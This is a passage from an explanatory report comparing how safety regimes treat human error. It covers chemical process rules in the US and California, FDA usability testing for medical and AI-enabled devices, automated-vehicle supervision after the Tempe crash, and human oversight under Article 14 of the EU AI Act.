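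Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general for being too long, too obscure and often written by consultants, with too little say for the people who operated the equipment. Leaving out operators is especially damaging to claims about people. An outside engineer can learn a good deal about a fuel pipe from drawings, but a written procedure won't show that the night shift does the steps in a different order.

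He proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them short, proportionate and easy to understand, and having the organisation prepare them itself.

### Leveson's critique and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that even a well-executed safety case encourages confirmation bias, because it asks engineers to show that a system is safe. People with this bias look for evidence that supports what they already believe and explain away the rest. Engineers find more dangers when they set out to show how a system could be unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis. She also objects that supporters had produced little careful evidence that safety cases work, and that probability estimates tend to leave out whatever is hard to quantify, including human decisions and management.

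Claims about people are easily biased in this way because operators, unlike pumps, usually have no failure records that an engineer must account for. An engineer who wants an operator to look reliable can leave out HEART's unfavourable conditions or assume that a second checker is independent, as some of the fuel storage companies did, perhaps in good faith.

Defenders accept much of this as a description of bad safety cases. Tim Kelly of the University of York did much to develop the graphical notation used in many safety cases. In *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), he listed failings that included cases written to excuse a finished design and cases that nobody used after approval. He regarded these as misuses that better practice and more sceptical review could correct.

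In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, proposed a correction that builds doubt into the argument. The writer lists the reasons for doubting each claim, known as defeaters, and gains confidence only by eliminating them. If the claim is that the operator will stop the transfer within 15 minutes, the defeaters might be that the alarm relies on the gauge that has stuck, that the operator is elsewhere on the site, or that a hundred other alarms are sounding. The company then needs evidence against each one. This answers part of Leveson's objection, but the people making the argument may still write the list, and they can leave out doubts they would rather not face.

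Defenders can also point out that a regulator can challenge an assumption only if someone has written it down. HSE's reviewers could object to a claimed error rate of one in a million because the company had to show how it reached that figure. But they also needed the competence and independence to doubt it, and they couldn't tell from documents alone whether an operator would have responded.

On-site checks address that weakness more directly, because the company no longer controls all the evidence when an inspector picks a critical task and asks an operator to walk through it. Critical task analysis also has the aim Leveson prefers, since the team starts from an accident and looks for ways people could cause it or fail to stop it. A regime that requires this analysis and checks it at the plant is less exposed to her criticism than one that only reviews the finished argument.

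Her complaint about the lack of evidence is harder to answer. Safety cases came in alongside new equipment, new regulators and the shock of major accidents, so a fall in accidents afterwards wouldn't show that the cases caused it. The inspection findings show that regulators can detect weak claims about people, but not how many accidents this has prevented.

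## Regimes that prescribe a hazard analysis

Federal rules require American chemical companies to carry out a process hazard analysis, deal with its findings and keep the record for inspectors. The companies don't have to persuade a federal regulator that a plant is safe before they run it. Since 1992 the analysis has had to address "human factors", and how much work that takes depends largely on how a company and its inspector interpret the term.

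### Two words in a list

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, wrote the 1992 rule. The current text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires the analysis to address seven matters: the hazards of the process, earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, the controls, what happens if the controls fail, the siting of the plant, human factors, and a qualitative evaluation of how a failure could harm employees. The rule does not define "human factors", though it does define "boiling point", "hot work" and "trade secret".

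The phrase "human factors" is vague partly because OSHA had decided against detailed specifications. The rule's preamble, OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), traces the rule to the gas release at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, and a leak in West Virginia that injured 135 the following year. OSHA then ran special inspections at chemical plants, and the resulting report concluded that specification standards "tend to freeze technology" and recommended rules on how companies manage hazards. In November 1990 Congress ordered OSHA to issue such a rule and listed 14 things it had to contain, from written safety information to accident investigations. Human factors was not on the list, so OSHA added the phrase itself.

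The company can use a HAZOP, a checklist, a fault tree, one of three other named methods or an appropriate equivalent. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, at least one employee who knows the process, and someone who knows the method, but no member has to know anything about human factors. The team doesn't have to estimate probabilities. It must update the analysis at least every five years, and the company must keep every version for the life of the process, but it doesn't have to send any of them to OSHA.

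A company can therefore meet the requirement on method with an ordinary HAZOP of normal operation, the kind of study that missed the importance of the level switch at Texas City. The rule requires written procedures for start-up, shutdown and emergencies, but it doesn't expressly require the hazard analysis team to go through them step by step.

The rule might not cover the invented tank. OSHA exempts flammable liquids in atmospheric tanks if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration, which is how depots normally store petrol. An American depot much like Buncefield could therefore fall outside the rule, whereas in Britain the quantity of petrol alone would bring it under COMAH. The rest of the example assumes that the tank belongs to a process the American rules do cover.

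### What the phrase has come to require

OSHA attached a non-mandatory compliance appendix that describes a hazard analysis as covering routine and non-routine human actions, along with equipment, instruments and utilities. OSHA's other explanatory material covers the operator's interface with the equipment, the number and frequency of tasks, unusual work schedules, and the clarity of displays and signs. These are performance influencing factors under another name. A team that followed this guidance for the tank would ask whether the operator can pick out the high-level alarm, what else the operator is doing at the time, and how long the shift is.

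In 2007, after the Texas City explosion, OSHA also began a national programme of refinery inspections in which inspectors worked from set lists of questions instead of deciding at each site what to look for. That makes enforcement more consistent, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with the rule's wording. An inspector can easily cite a company whose analysis never mentions people, but it is much harder to cite one whose analysis lists "operator error" as a cause and "operator training" as a safeguard. The company can say that it addressed human factors, and the rule doesn't specify how well it must do so.

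Other parts of the rule deal with people more concretely. Companies must certify every year that their operating procedures are current, give operators refresher training at least every three years, set safe practices for opening pipes and equipment, and tell contractors about the hazards near their work. Several of these duties relate directly to what went wrong at Deer Park, and an inspector may find it simpler to rely on one of them than to argue about human factors.

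The duty to review changes covers chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but the list does not mention staffing. Suppose the company cuts the night shift at the tank from two operators to one. The remaining operator now has to answer the alarm while doing the other person's work, which could easily matter more than a new valve. Unless the cut also alters a procedure or something else on the list, the text doesn't clearly require a review.

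### The EPA's parallel rule

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a similar rule in 1996 to protect the public and the environment as well as workers. The rule sorts processes into three programmes by the threat they pose. Program 1 has few requirements and applies where an accident would not reach the public. Program 3 has the most, and its accident prevention duties, which the EPA calls "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's, include the same undefined phrase.

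Program 2 covers simpler processes, often at smaller businesses. According to eCFR, the company's review must identify opportunities for "human errors that could cause an accidental release" and the safeguards that prevent those errors. This is a clearer instruction to look for human error than a refinery gets. A refinery that reads "human factors" narrowly could comment on the layout of its control room without considering how someone might overfill a tank.

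The EPA has revised the rule repeatedly. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) recounts that the agency added requirements in 2017, paused most of them before they took effect, withdrew or modified many in 2019 and restored many in 2024. EPA (2024) justified the 2024 changes by noting that serious accidents continued to occur. The agency announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and on 24 February 2026 it published a proposal to undo much of it.

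The table compares the parts of the 2024 rule that most affect people in Program 3, as they appear in the eCFR, with the changes in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

| Matter | Rule as amended in 2024 | Proposal of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors in the hazard analysis | Required | No change |
| Accident investigations | After a reportable accident, the company must find root causes by a recognised method | No change |
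| Consulting employees | On the hazard analysis and on how the company resolves its findings | On the hazard analysis, with no separate duty covering the findings |
| Stopping the process | Employees who know the process may recommend a shutdown, and a qualified operator in charge may order one | Removed |
| Reporting hazards | Employees may report to the company or the EPA, anonymously if they wish | Removed |
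| Outside audits | After one reportable accident | Either removed, or required after two accidents in five years and only for a ten-year trial |
| Safer technology | Refineries and chemical makers must consider it, and some must adopt at least one measure | Companies must consider it for new processes only |

The proposal doesn't change the human factors duty, though it revises other items in the same list, and it also keeps the Program 2 wording on human error. However, it would remove several provisions that could make the duty effective. If the tank's operator believes the alarm but has to find a supervisor before stopping the transfer, several of the 15 minutes are lost. The 2024 rule addresses that delay by giving a qualified operator in charge the authority to stop the transfer. If the duty to consult on findings is removed, employees could help identify a badly placed stop button but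 have no say when the company decides to retrain them instead of moving it.

Most of these provisions only take effect on 10 May 2027, so companies may never have to comply with some of them. Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) reports that the EPA extended the deadline for comments on the proposal to 11 May 2026. Lawsuits over the 2024 rule are on hold while the agency decides, according to DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive risk management program* (2026). Press reports in early July still described the changes as a proposal.

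### The argument over the rollback

The EPA estimates that its proposal would save industry $235–240 million a year. About $169 million of that comes from no longer requiring some plants to adopt safer technology, and about $11 million from the changes to employee participation. The agency also wants its rule to match OSHA's again, and it objects to imposing burdensome requirements without "specific data" showing that they reduce accidents.

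The cost argument has some force. The EPA calculates that accidents at the plants that would have to adopt safer technology cost an average of $278 million a year, so the requirement would have to prevent about 60% of that cost to pay for itself. The agency knows of no data suggesting that the requirement would prevent even half. It acknowledges that its figure leaves out some kinds of damage, and because the figure is a ten-year average, it may also leave out the rare disaster that the rule exists mainly to prevent.

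The demand for specific data is harder to defend as a general test, because very little in this field would pass it. Nobody has produced such data to show that the human factors duty prevents accidents either, and the EPA proposes to keep that duty. The provisions on employees are also cheap by comparison, costing $11 million a year across roughly 11,500 facilities, an average of under $1,000 per facility.

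The agency's own figures also weaken its case against outside audits after a first accident. It argues that many audits would be wasted because 522 of the 801 facilities with an accident between 2004 and 2013 had no other within ten years. But the remaining 35% did have another. Between 2014 and 2023, only 757 facilities had any reportable accident, about 7% of the number registered in 2023. A facility that has had one accident is therefore about five times as likely to have one in the next ten years as a facility picked at random. Part of the difference must be due to size, since more can go wrong at a large refinery than at a small cold store, but a first accident is still a reasonable basis for deciding which facilities to audit.

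### California and Contra Costa County

Two sets of rules in California are more prescriptive. One is the Industrial Safety Ordinance in Contra Costa County, which has several oil refineries. The ordinance took effect in 1999 and requires each site it covers to have a written human factors programme that follows the county's guidance, last revised in July 2024. The programme must include human factors in hazard analyses, accident investigations, operating procedures and training.

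The guidance includes checklists of latent conditions, which are hidden weaknesses such as poor labelling or heavy workload. A HAZOP team usually considers these only when a particular deviation brings them up. With a checklist, the team has to look for them directly. At the tank, it might find that two valves have nearly identical labels before anyone opens the wrong one.

The ordinance also closes the gap over staffing by requiring a site to review reorganisations and permanent changes in staff numbers in operations, maintenance, safety and emergency response. Cutting the night shift at the tank from two people to one would require a review. Employees and their representatives must take part in developing the programme, which gives the people on that shift a way to object before the cut.

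California adopted a rule for refineries across the state in 2017, five years after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. As adopted, it defines human factors in terms of how well machines, operations and working environments match what people can do. It then names what the company must evaluate:

- staffing, fatigue, shift work and overtime
- the complexity of each task and the time it takes
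- training and experience
- the interface between people and equipment, and the physical difficulty of the work
- communication and the clarity of procedures

For process controls, the company must also consider error-proof mechanisms and automatic alerts and shutdowns. It must include the written analysis in hazard analyses, investigations and major changes, and assess its operating and maintenance procedures in the same way. Staffing cuts and longer shifts need their own review.

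An inspector in California therefore has much firmer grounds for objecting. If the analysis of the tank lists the alarm response as a safeguard but doesn't address whether one operator has time to carry it out, the company has omitted something the rule names. Under the federal rule, the inspector and the company would end up arguing about what "human factors" means.

Before 1992, OSHA accepted the objection that detailed rules discourage companies from improving on current practice. That objection applies less to a list of questions than to a list of equipment, because a company that must consider fatigue can still choose its method. The larger danger is that a tired team will tick every item without visiting the plant. A Californian inspector would need to check a task or two on the plant, as HSE's inspectors do, to know whether the team had done a good analysis or only filled in the form.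 Neither Californian regime requires error probabilities.

### American nuclear practice

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires anyone applying to license a new reactor design to have a probabilistic model of how the plant could suffer severe damage. The model includes human errors as well as equipment failures.

Under the NRC's model for reviewing human factors, the applicant identifies the important human actions using both the risk model and the ordinary engineering analysis. The applicant has to show that the displays, procedures, staffing and training support those actions, and to test the finished design with crews in a simulator. The risk model helps determine which actions need the closest scrutiny, and the simulator tests can show that one of its assumptions was wrong.

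A common way to find the important actions is to calculate how much the risk would rise if people always got a given action wrong. The calculation for the invented tank gave 0.0001 overflows a year, with the alarm response failing one time in ten and the trip one time in 100. If operators never responded to the alarm, the tank would overflow ten times as often (0.001 times a year). If technicians always left the trip on bypass, it would overflow 100 times as often (0.01 times a year). Restoring the trip after a test is the more important action by this measure, although most people would probably think of the alarm first.

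The ranking depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. If operators actually miss half the alarms, the tank already overflows 0.0005 times a year, and assuming that they miss all of them only doubles the figure. The alarm response would then look unimportant because operators already perform it poorly. NRC partly guards against this by using ordinary engineering analysis alongside the model, since an engineer can call an action important whatever the model shows.

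A chemical company would find all this expensive. A reactor design has one large risk model that many specialists maintain, whereas a chemical site may run dozens of different processes and change them often. The company could still use the calculation, which takes a few minutes once a layer of protection analysis exists.

### The regimes compared

The table covers the main rules in Britain, Norway, Australia and the United States. The EU's rules for chemical sites closely resemble the British ones.

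| Regime | What brings a company under it | What it must analyse about people | Error probabilities | Who reviews the work | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, chemical sites | Dangerous substances above set quantities | Operational causes of major accidents; guidance adds critical tasks | Not required | HSE or the nuclear regulator, with the environmental regulator | Before construction and operation, then at least every five years (upper-tier sites) |
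| Britain, offshore | Running an installation | Major accident hazards; guidance adds critical tasks | Not required | HSE, which must accept the case | Before operation |
| Britain, nuclear | A site licence | Human actions that affect safety | Expected | The nuclear regulator's specialists | Before and during operation |
| Norway, offshore | Offshore petroleum activities | How design limits human error | Optional, within a mostly numerical risk analysis | The regulator, by audit | Before activities that need consent |
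| Australia, offshore | Running a facility | Major accidents; guidance adds human error | Not required | NOPSEMA, which must accept the case | Before operation |
| US, OSHA | Listed chemicals above set quantities, or 10,000 pounds of flammables | "Human factors" | Not required | The company; OSHA at the sites it inspects | Before a new plant starts, then every five years |
| US, EPA | Listed substances above set quantities | "Human factors" (Program 3) or opportunities for human error (Program 2) | Not required | The company, by audit every three years; the EPA at the sites it inspects | At least every five years (Program 3) |
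| California | Running a refinery | A named list, including staffing, fatigue and task time | Not required | State inspectors | With each hazard analysis, investigation or major change |
| Contra Costa County | Running a refinery or chemical plant that the ordinance covers | Latent conditions, procedures and staffing changes | Not required | County auditors | With each hazard analysis, investigation or staffing change |
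| US, nuclear | A reactor licence | Important human actions | Required in the risk model for new designs | NRC | Before licensing and when a change affects an important action |

Regimes that explicitly mention human factors don't always review them more rigorously. Britain's chemical regulations never mention human error, yet inspectors there have written criteria and can call in a specialist. OSHA's rule does mention human factors, but the company judges its own analysis until an inspector arrives, which may be after an accident.

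### Whether any of this reduces accidents

The EPA's accident records are the nearest thing to a test of the American rules. Companies reported 147 accidents in 2014, when the EPA had 12,396 registered facilities, and 81 in 2023, when it had 11,510. That is a drop from about 12 accidents per 1,000 facilities to 7, or 41%, so the smaller number of facilities explains little of it. (The agency gives the same two counts elsewhere as the totals for Program 3 alone, and both descriptions can't be right unless no other facility had an accident in either year.)

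The EPA takes the fall in accidents as evidence that most companies already had good prevention programmes. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that the figures come from before the main provisions of the 2024 rule applied, and points to the 335 accidents in those ten years that had effects beyond the site. The objection is correct that the figures can't show whether the newer provisions would have helped, but they also don't show that the older rule caused the improvement. That rule had been in force since the 1990s, and recorded accidents could also have fallen because companies closed old plants, installed better equipment or reported less. The EPA asks for comments on how to treat companies that failed to report an accident.

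*Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports the opposite trend, with releases that injured or killed people rising by nearly 50% "in recent years". It doesn't name the years, so readers can't compare its figure directly with the EPA's. Both could be true if the two counts cover different sites or kinds of accident.

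Comparing places with different rules should be more informative, and the EPA has tried this. In 2019 it found that states and localities with safer-technology requirements similar to its own did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole, and it withdrew the federal requirement. By 2022 it had changed its view of the evidence because New Jersey, the main example, had between zero and two accidents a year in the relevant industries, too few to support a conclusion.

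Even a very effective rule can fail to show up in ten years of accident data. Suppose a state would average one accident a year without a rule, and the rule halves that. Over ten years the state should have about five accidents instead of ten. If the rule did nothing, the chance of four or fewer accidents would be only about 3%, so a count that low would be fairly convincing evidence that the rule worked. But if the rule did halve the risk, the chance of four or fewer would still be only 44%, so the data would more often than not fail to show the effect. Contra Costa County has the same difficulty because it has only a handful of large sites.

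Comparing regimes by damage is even less reliable than comparing them by number of accidents, because a few events cause most of the damage. Among 43 American refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, six accounted for 89% of the accident costs between 2014 and 2023. A single explosion could reverse a comparison between two regimes.

Different definitions also complicate international comparisons. In the EU, companies must report an accident for on-site injuries only if someone dies or at least six people are in hospital for a day, although the quantity released or harm outside the site can also trigger a report. The American threshold for injuries is much lower. A country can therefore appear more dangerous because it counts smaller accidents.

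The EPA's alternative proposal on audits would create a chance to collect better evidence. For ten years, facilities with two accidents in five years would have to hire an outside auditor, and the agency suggests comparing their accident records before and after. This comparison alone would probably make the audits look effective even if they were useless, because facilities would qualify after an unusually bad few years. Most would improve anyway, just as 65% of facilities with an accident between 2004 and 2013 had none in the next ten years. The agency would also need a group of similar facilities with the same record but no audit, which the proposal doesn't provide for.

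## Rules on user error where the maker does not employ the user

A chemical company whose operators miss an alarm can retrain them, change their shifts or add a second person to the control room. The maker of an infusion pump can't do any of this for the nurses who use it. It doesn't choose them, doesn't know how tired they are, and may never learn that one of them pressed the wrong button. Its evidence about user error has to come from the pump's design and from tests with people like its intended users.

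Product regulators use the term "use error" for a user's action or omission that produces a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. If a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds because nothing on the screen shows that the pump takes the weight in kilograms, that is a use error, and the maker has to deal with it.

Medical devices have the most detailed rules of this kind. The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out the process a maker should follow. In the United States, makers also use *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many devices before they go on sale. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from it has to show the FDA that its alternative meets the law. The FDA first revised the guidance in August 2026, mainly to update its terminology.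 According to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), from the consultancy Emergo by UL, the expectations for testing did not fundamentally change.

### From users to critical tasks

The maker first describes who will use the device, where, and through what controls, displays and instructions. People who use a blood glucose meter may have eyesight or nerves damaged by diabetes. A hospital room may be dark or noisy, or hold several models of the same type of pump.

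The maker then breaks the use of the device into tasks. FDA divides the use of a glucose meter into seven tasks: insert the test strip, lance a finger, apply the blood, wait, read the value, interpret it and decide what to do. Watching someone do the first four perfectly does not show whether they understand the result.

FDA considers a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care, however unlikely the error is. It considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine, and notes that makers discover many use errors only when they watch people use the device. IEC 62366-1 uses whole sequences of use that could lead to harm, rather than single tasks, but it also lets the maker select sequences for the final test by the severity of the potential harm.

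The maker identifies possible errors from complaints about similar devices, reports in public databases and expert judgement. It also runs early tests with mock-ups, in which participants can think aloud as they work. Employees may take part in these tests, although they know the product too well to be typical users.

A maker that finds a problem should follow the hierarchy of controls, with warnings and training as the last resort. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a user connects the fresh and used fluid to the wrong ports on a dialysis machine because the containers look alike and have identical connectors. A clearer label might help, but different connectors would make the mistake impossible.

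### The validation test

The maker tests the final design with representative users, who perform every critical task in realistic conditions. Participants may no longer think aloud, because people don't do that in normal use, and the maker's employees can take part only in rare cases. Participants get the same training as real users, which may be none. If they are trained, the maker must wait between an hour and several days before the test, because people forget.

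Observers record errors, hesitation and close calls, in which someone makes an error but recovers before it does harm. They then interview each participant about every problem. In another of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. The observers cannot tell why from watching, but in the interviews the three say that the options on the screen confused them. Two participants who made no error mention the same difficulty. The maker redesigns the screen, repeats the test and finds no further errors on that task.

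The FDA doesn't accept a promise to fix a serious problem in the next version of the device. It accepts "additional training" as a remedy only if the maker has data showing that the training works.

Some errors remain after every reasonable change to a device. In a hypothetical test of a glucose meter, several participants skip the disinfectant wipe, although they have read the warning and know the risk of infection. One reason they give is "that's just not how I do it". The agency would accept the remaining risk because a further change to the meter would probably not help and the benefits outweigh the risk.

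Makers are not expected to design against abnormal use. Research Collective, a consultancy, reports that the 2026 revision defines this as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is beyond any further reasonable control through the user interface. Because of the second condition, a maker cannot dismiss a common shortcut as abnormal, even a deliberate one, if a different design would discourage it. The maker judges this first, so a reviewer should look closely at any awkward result the maker has classified as abnormal use.

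### What 15 participants can show

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses and patients count as separate groups, as do adults and children, so a pump for nurses, adult patients and children would need at least 45 participants. IEC 62366-1 sets no minimum.

The figure of 15 comes largely from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people tried one piece of software. For each of several sample sizes, Faulkner then drew 100 samples from the results. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%. These are percentages of the problems the study identified, so they exclude any rarer problems that all 60 people missed.

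A simple calculation shows the limits. It assumes that every participant is equally likely to make a given error, which, as FDA rightly points out, is unrealistic.

| Chance that a participant makes the error | Chance that a test with 15 people reveals it | With 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | 54% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 26% |

The test is therefore good at finding design faults that cause many people to make errors, but it usually misses rare errors. If an error happens once in 100 uses, a hospital that used a pump 10,000 times a year could expect about 100 cases, yet six out of seven tests with 15 people would miss it. If all 15 people succeed, that is fairly strong evidence only that the error rate is below about 18%, by the standard used earlier for the 29 alarm drills.

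FDA treats the test as qualitative, meant to find and correct the causes of errors, and sets no acceptable error rate. A maker can't use a clean result as a human error probability in a risk calculation.

### How much of this the regulator sees

Until recently, medical device makers had no settled rule on how much human factors information to submit to the FDA. The agency issued a draft list of high-priority device types in 2016 and replaced it in 2022 with a draft based on risk (Federal Register, 2026). The final version came out in May 2026 and took effect on 1 August. FDA officials explained its three categories in a town hall for industry (*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, 2026).

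| Category | When it applies | What the maker submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change that doesn't affect users, uses, settings, the interface, training or labels | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | No new or affected critical tasks, or good reasons why a new test is unnecessary | A detailed explanation |
| 3 | Critical tasks that need new validation evidence | A full report, with the risk analysis and test results |

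If the maker gives an implanted infusion pump a larger reservoir but doctors program it as before, the change falls into category 2. Replacing the programming device's monochrome screen with a touchscreen and new menus falls into category 3, partly because such pumps have a history of use errors.

In one of the examples, the maker of software that helps doctors find lesions in the gut improves the detection algorithm but does not change the screen. FDA puts this change in category 1, which is reasonable if doctors use the new version as they used the old one, but they may not. In a hypothetical case, the old algorithm misses 20 lesions in 100 and doctors find half of those themselves, so 10 go unnoticed. The new algorithm misses only 10, but doctors have come to trust it and find just one of them, so nine still go unnoticed and patients hardly benefit.

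The category only determines which human factors documents a maker submits. The maker must do the analysis whatever the category, and clinical studies may still show how doctors and software perform together.

### What FDA expects of AI-enabled devices

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers those studies. Where a person interprets the output, the agency recommends considering how well the person and the software perform together, as well as how accurate the software is alone. For software that helps doctors read medical images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares how the intended users perform with and without the software. A reader study can detect the problem in the lesion example if the doctors have used the software long enough to start trusting it.

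FDA also warns that users may be unable to check an AI recommendation, because even a full description of a large neural network may not explain its output. The danger is greater when users have little training in interpreting such outputs or must act quickly, or when the maker keeps updating the model. If the device has a critical task, the maker should run the usual validation test. Otherwise, the maker may still need to show that users can find, understand and apply the information, and may have to consider misreadings that would cause less than serious harm.

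The draft includes a fictional example that shows how easily someone could misinterpret an output. Software analyses heart traces for "Disease X", correctly flags 87% of patients who have it and correctly clears 83% of those who don't. Its summary states that 56% of the patients it flags have the disease, which is true when 20% of all patients have it, as in the example's data. In a clinic where only 2% have it, fewer than 10% of flagged patients would have the disease, so a doctor who read the summary correctly and relied on the 56% would greatly overestimate a flagged patient's chance of having it.

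The draft does not bind makers. FDA put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, which it works through as resources allow. In August 2026 the agency also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots that advise patients. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to assess such devices somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, first testing their knowledge and safe behaviour and then gathering evidence from realistic use. The risk would depend on how much the device does by itself and on the harm a wrong output could cause. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), FDA acknowledges that some users may not recognise wrong outputs and may rely on them. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty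 before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would weaken protection against use errors, since a patient who doesn't recognise a wrong answer is unlikely to report it.

### Automated vehicles and UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety of automated vehicles and similar products, first published in 2020. It requires the developer to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. It gives long lists of matters that the safety case has to address, so that a developer can't overlook them, but it sets no pass mark for driving.

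The standard is meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision, but the safety case still has to consider people. Passengers may leave a door open or interfere with the controls. Pedestrians and other drivers may behave unpredictably, and a mechanic may refit a sensor at the wrong angle. Someone or something also has to take over the human driver's other tasks, such as noticing smoke or checking that a child has a seat belt on. If the safety case relies on a mechanic to find a damaged sensor, the developer needs evidence that mechanics will find it.

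Developers usually test autonomous vehicles with a person behind the wheel who is supposed to take over when the software fails. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Philip Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, and Beth Osyk argued that the developer has to show that this person stays alert, can react in time and can correct the kinds of failure that actually occur. They also pointed out that supervision can get harder as the software improves. To use made-up numbers, if a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles, and a driver kept alert by these mistakes misses one in 1,000, an uncorrected mistake occurs every 10,000 miles. If the software improves until it makes a mistake only every 1,000 miles, but the bored driver now misses one in five, an uncorrected mistake occurs every 5,000 miles, which makes the test twice as dangerous.

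### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee sat behind the wheel to monitor the system. The NTSB found that the employee had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to prevent violent braking at false alarms. Uber relied on the driver to handle real emergencies during that second, but the system did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

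The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes with watching a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video it had of its drivers at work.

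The driver was a weak safeguard when judged by the conditions for a layer of protection. She had no alarm to respond to. Her inattention wasn't independent of the software, because long periods of uneventful automated driving make inattention more likely. Uber could have used the video to audit her performance but seldom did. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the collision, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

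Before resuming tests on public roads, Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring drivers in real time and removed the one-second delay. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Uber employed this driver, so it could train her, watch her and change her shifts, but the arrangement still failed. A carmaker that sells a system to the public and expects the buyer to supervise it has none of those powers. It would need stronger evidence from design and testing than Uber had, and probably a device in the car that detects when the driver stops paying attention.

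### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 extends the same problem to many other products. It classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in regulated products. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

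- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar means

The provider may build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a bank buys a credit-scoring system, for example, the bank employs the person who checks the scores, but the provider designed the screen that person uses.

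Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but the duty it imposes is modest. Someone can know about the bias and still accept a wrong score at the end of a long day. A provider might also try to satisfy this part of the article with a paragraph in the manual, which is the weakest kind of control in the medical device guidance. A regulator would have grounds to object, because Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before they rely on information and training.

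Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, argue that oversight is too narrow an aim and that the whole arrangement of people, technology and organisation should keep people in control, given human abilities and limits. They report that in a crisis people can take ten minutes to notice a problem, understand it and act correctly. If a system can do harm in one minute, a stop button would satisfy the wording about stopping without protecting anyone.

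The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second check adds less if both people look at the same two photographs and the same high score from the machine. The rule addresses their independence only with the word "separately", so how independent they are depends on how the deployer organises the check.

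### When the duties apply, and what counts as proof

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission gave delays in writing the technical standards as one of its main reasons for proposing the change.

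The EU AI Act doesn't clearly require anyone to prove that human oversight works. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but doesn't require a test with typical users, and it sets no number of participants or share of errors that the overseer has to catch. The provider must assess in the technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs, but it can do this without watching anyone use them. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also checks its own compliance.

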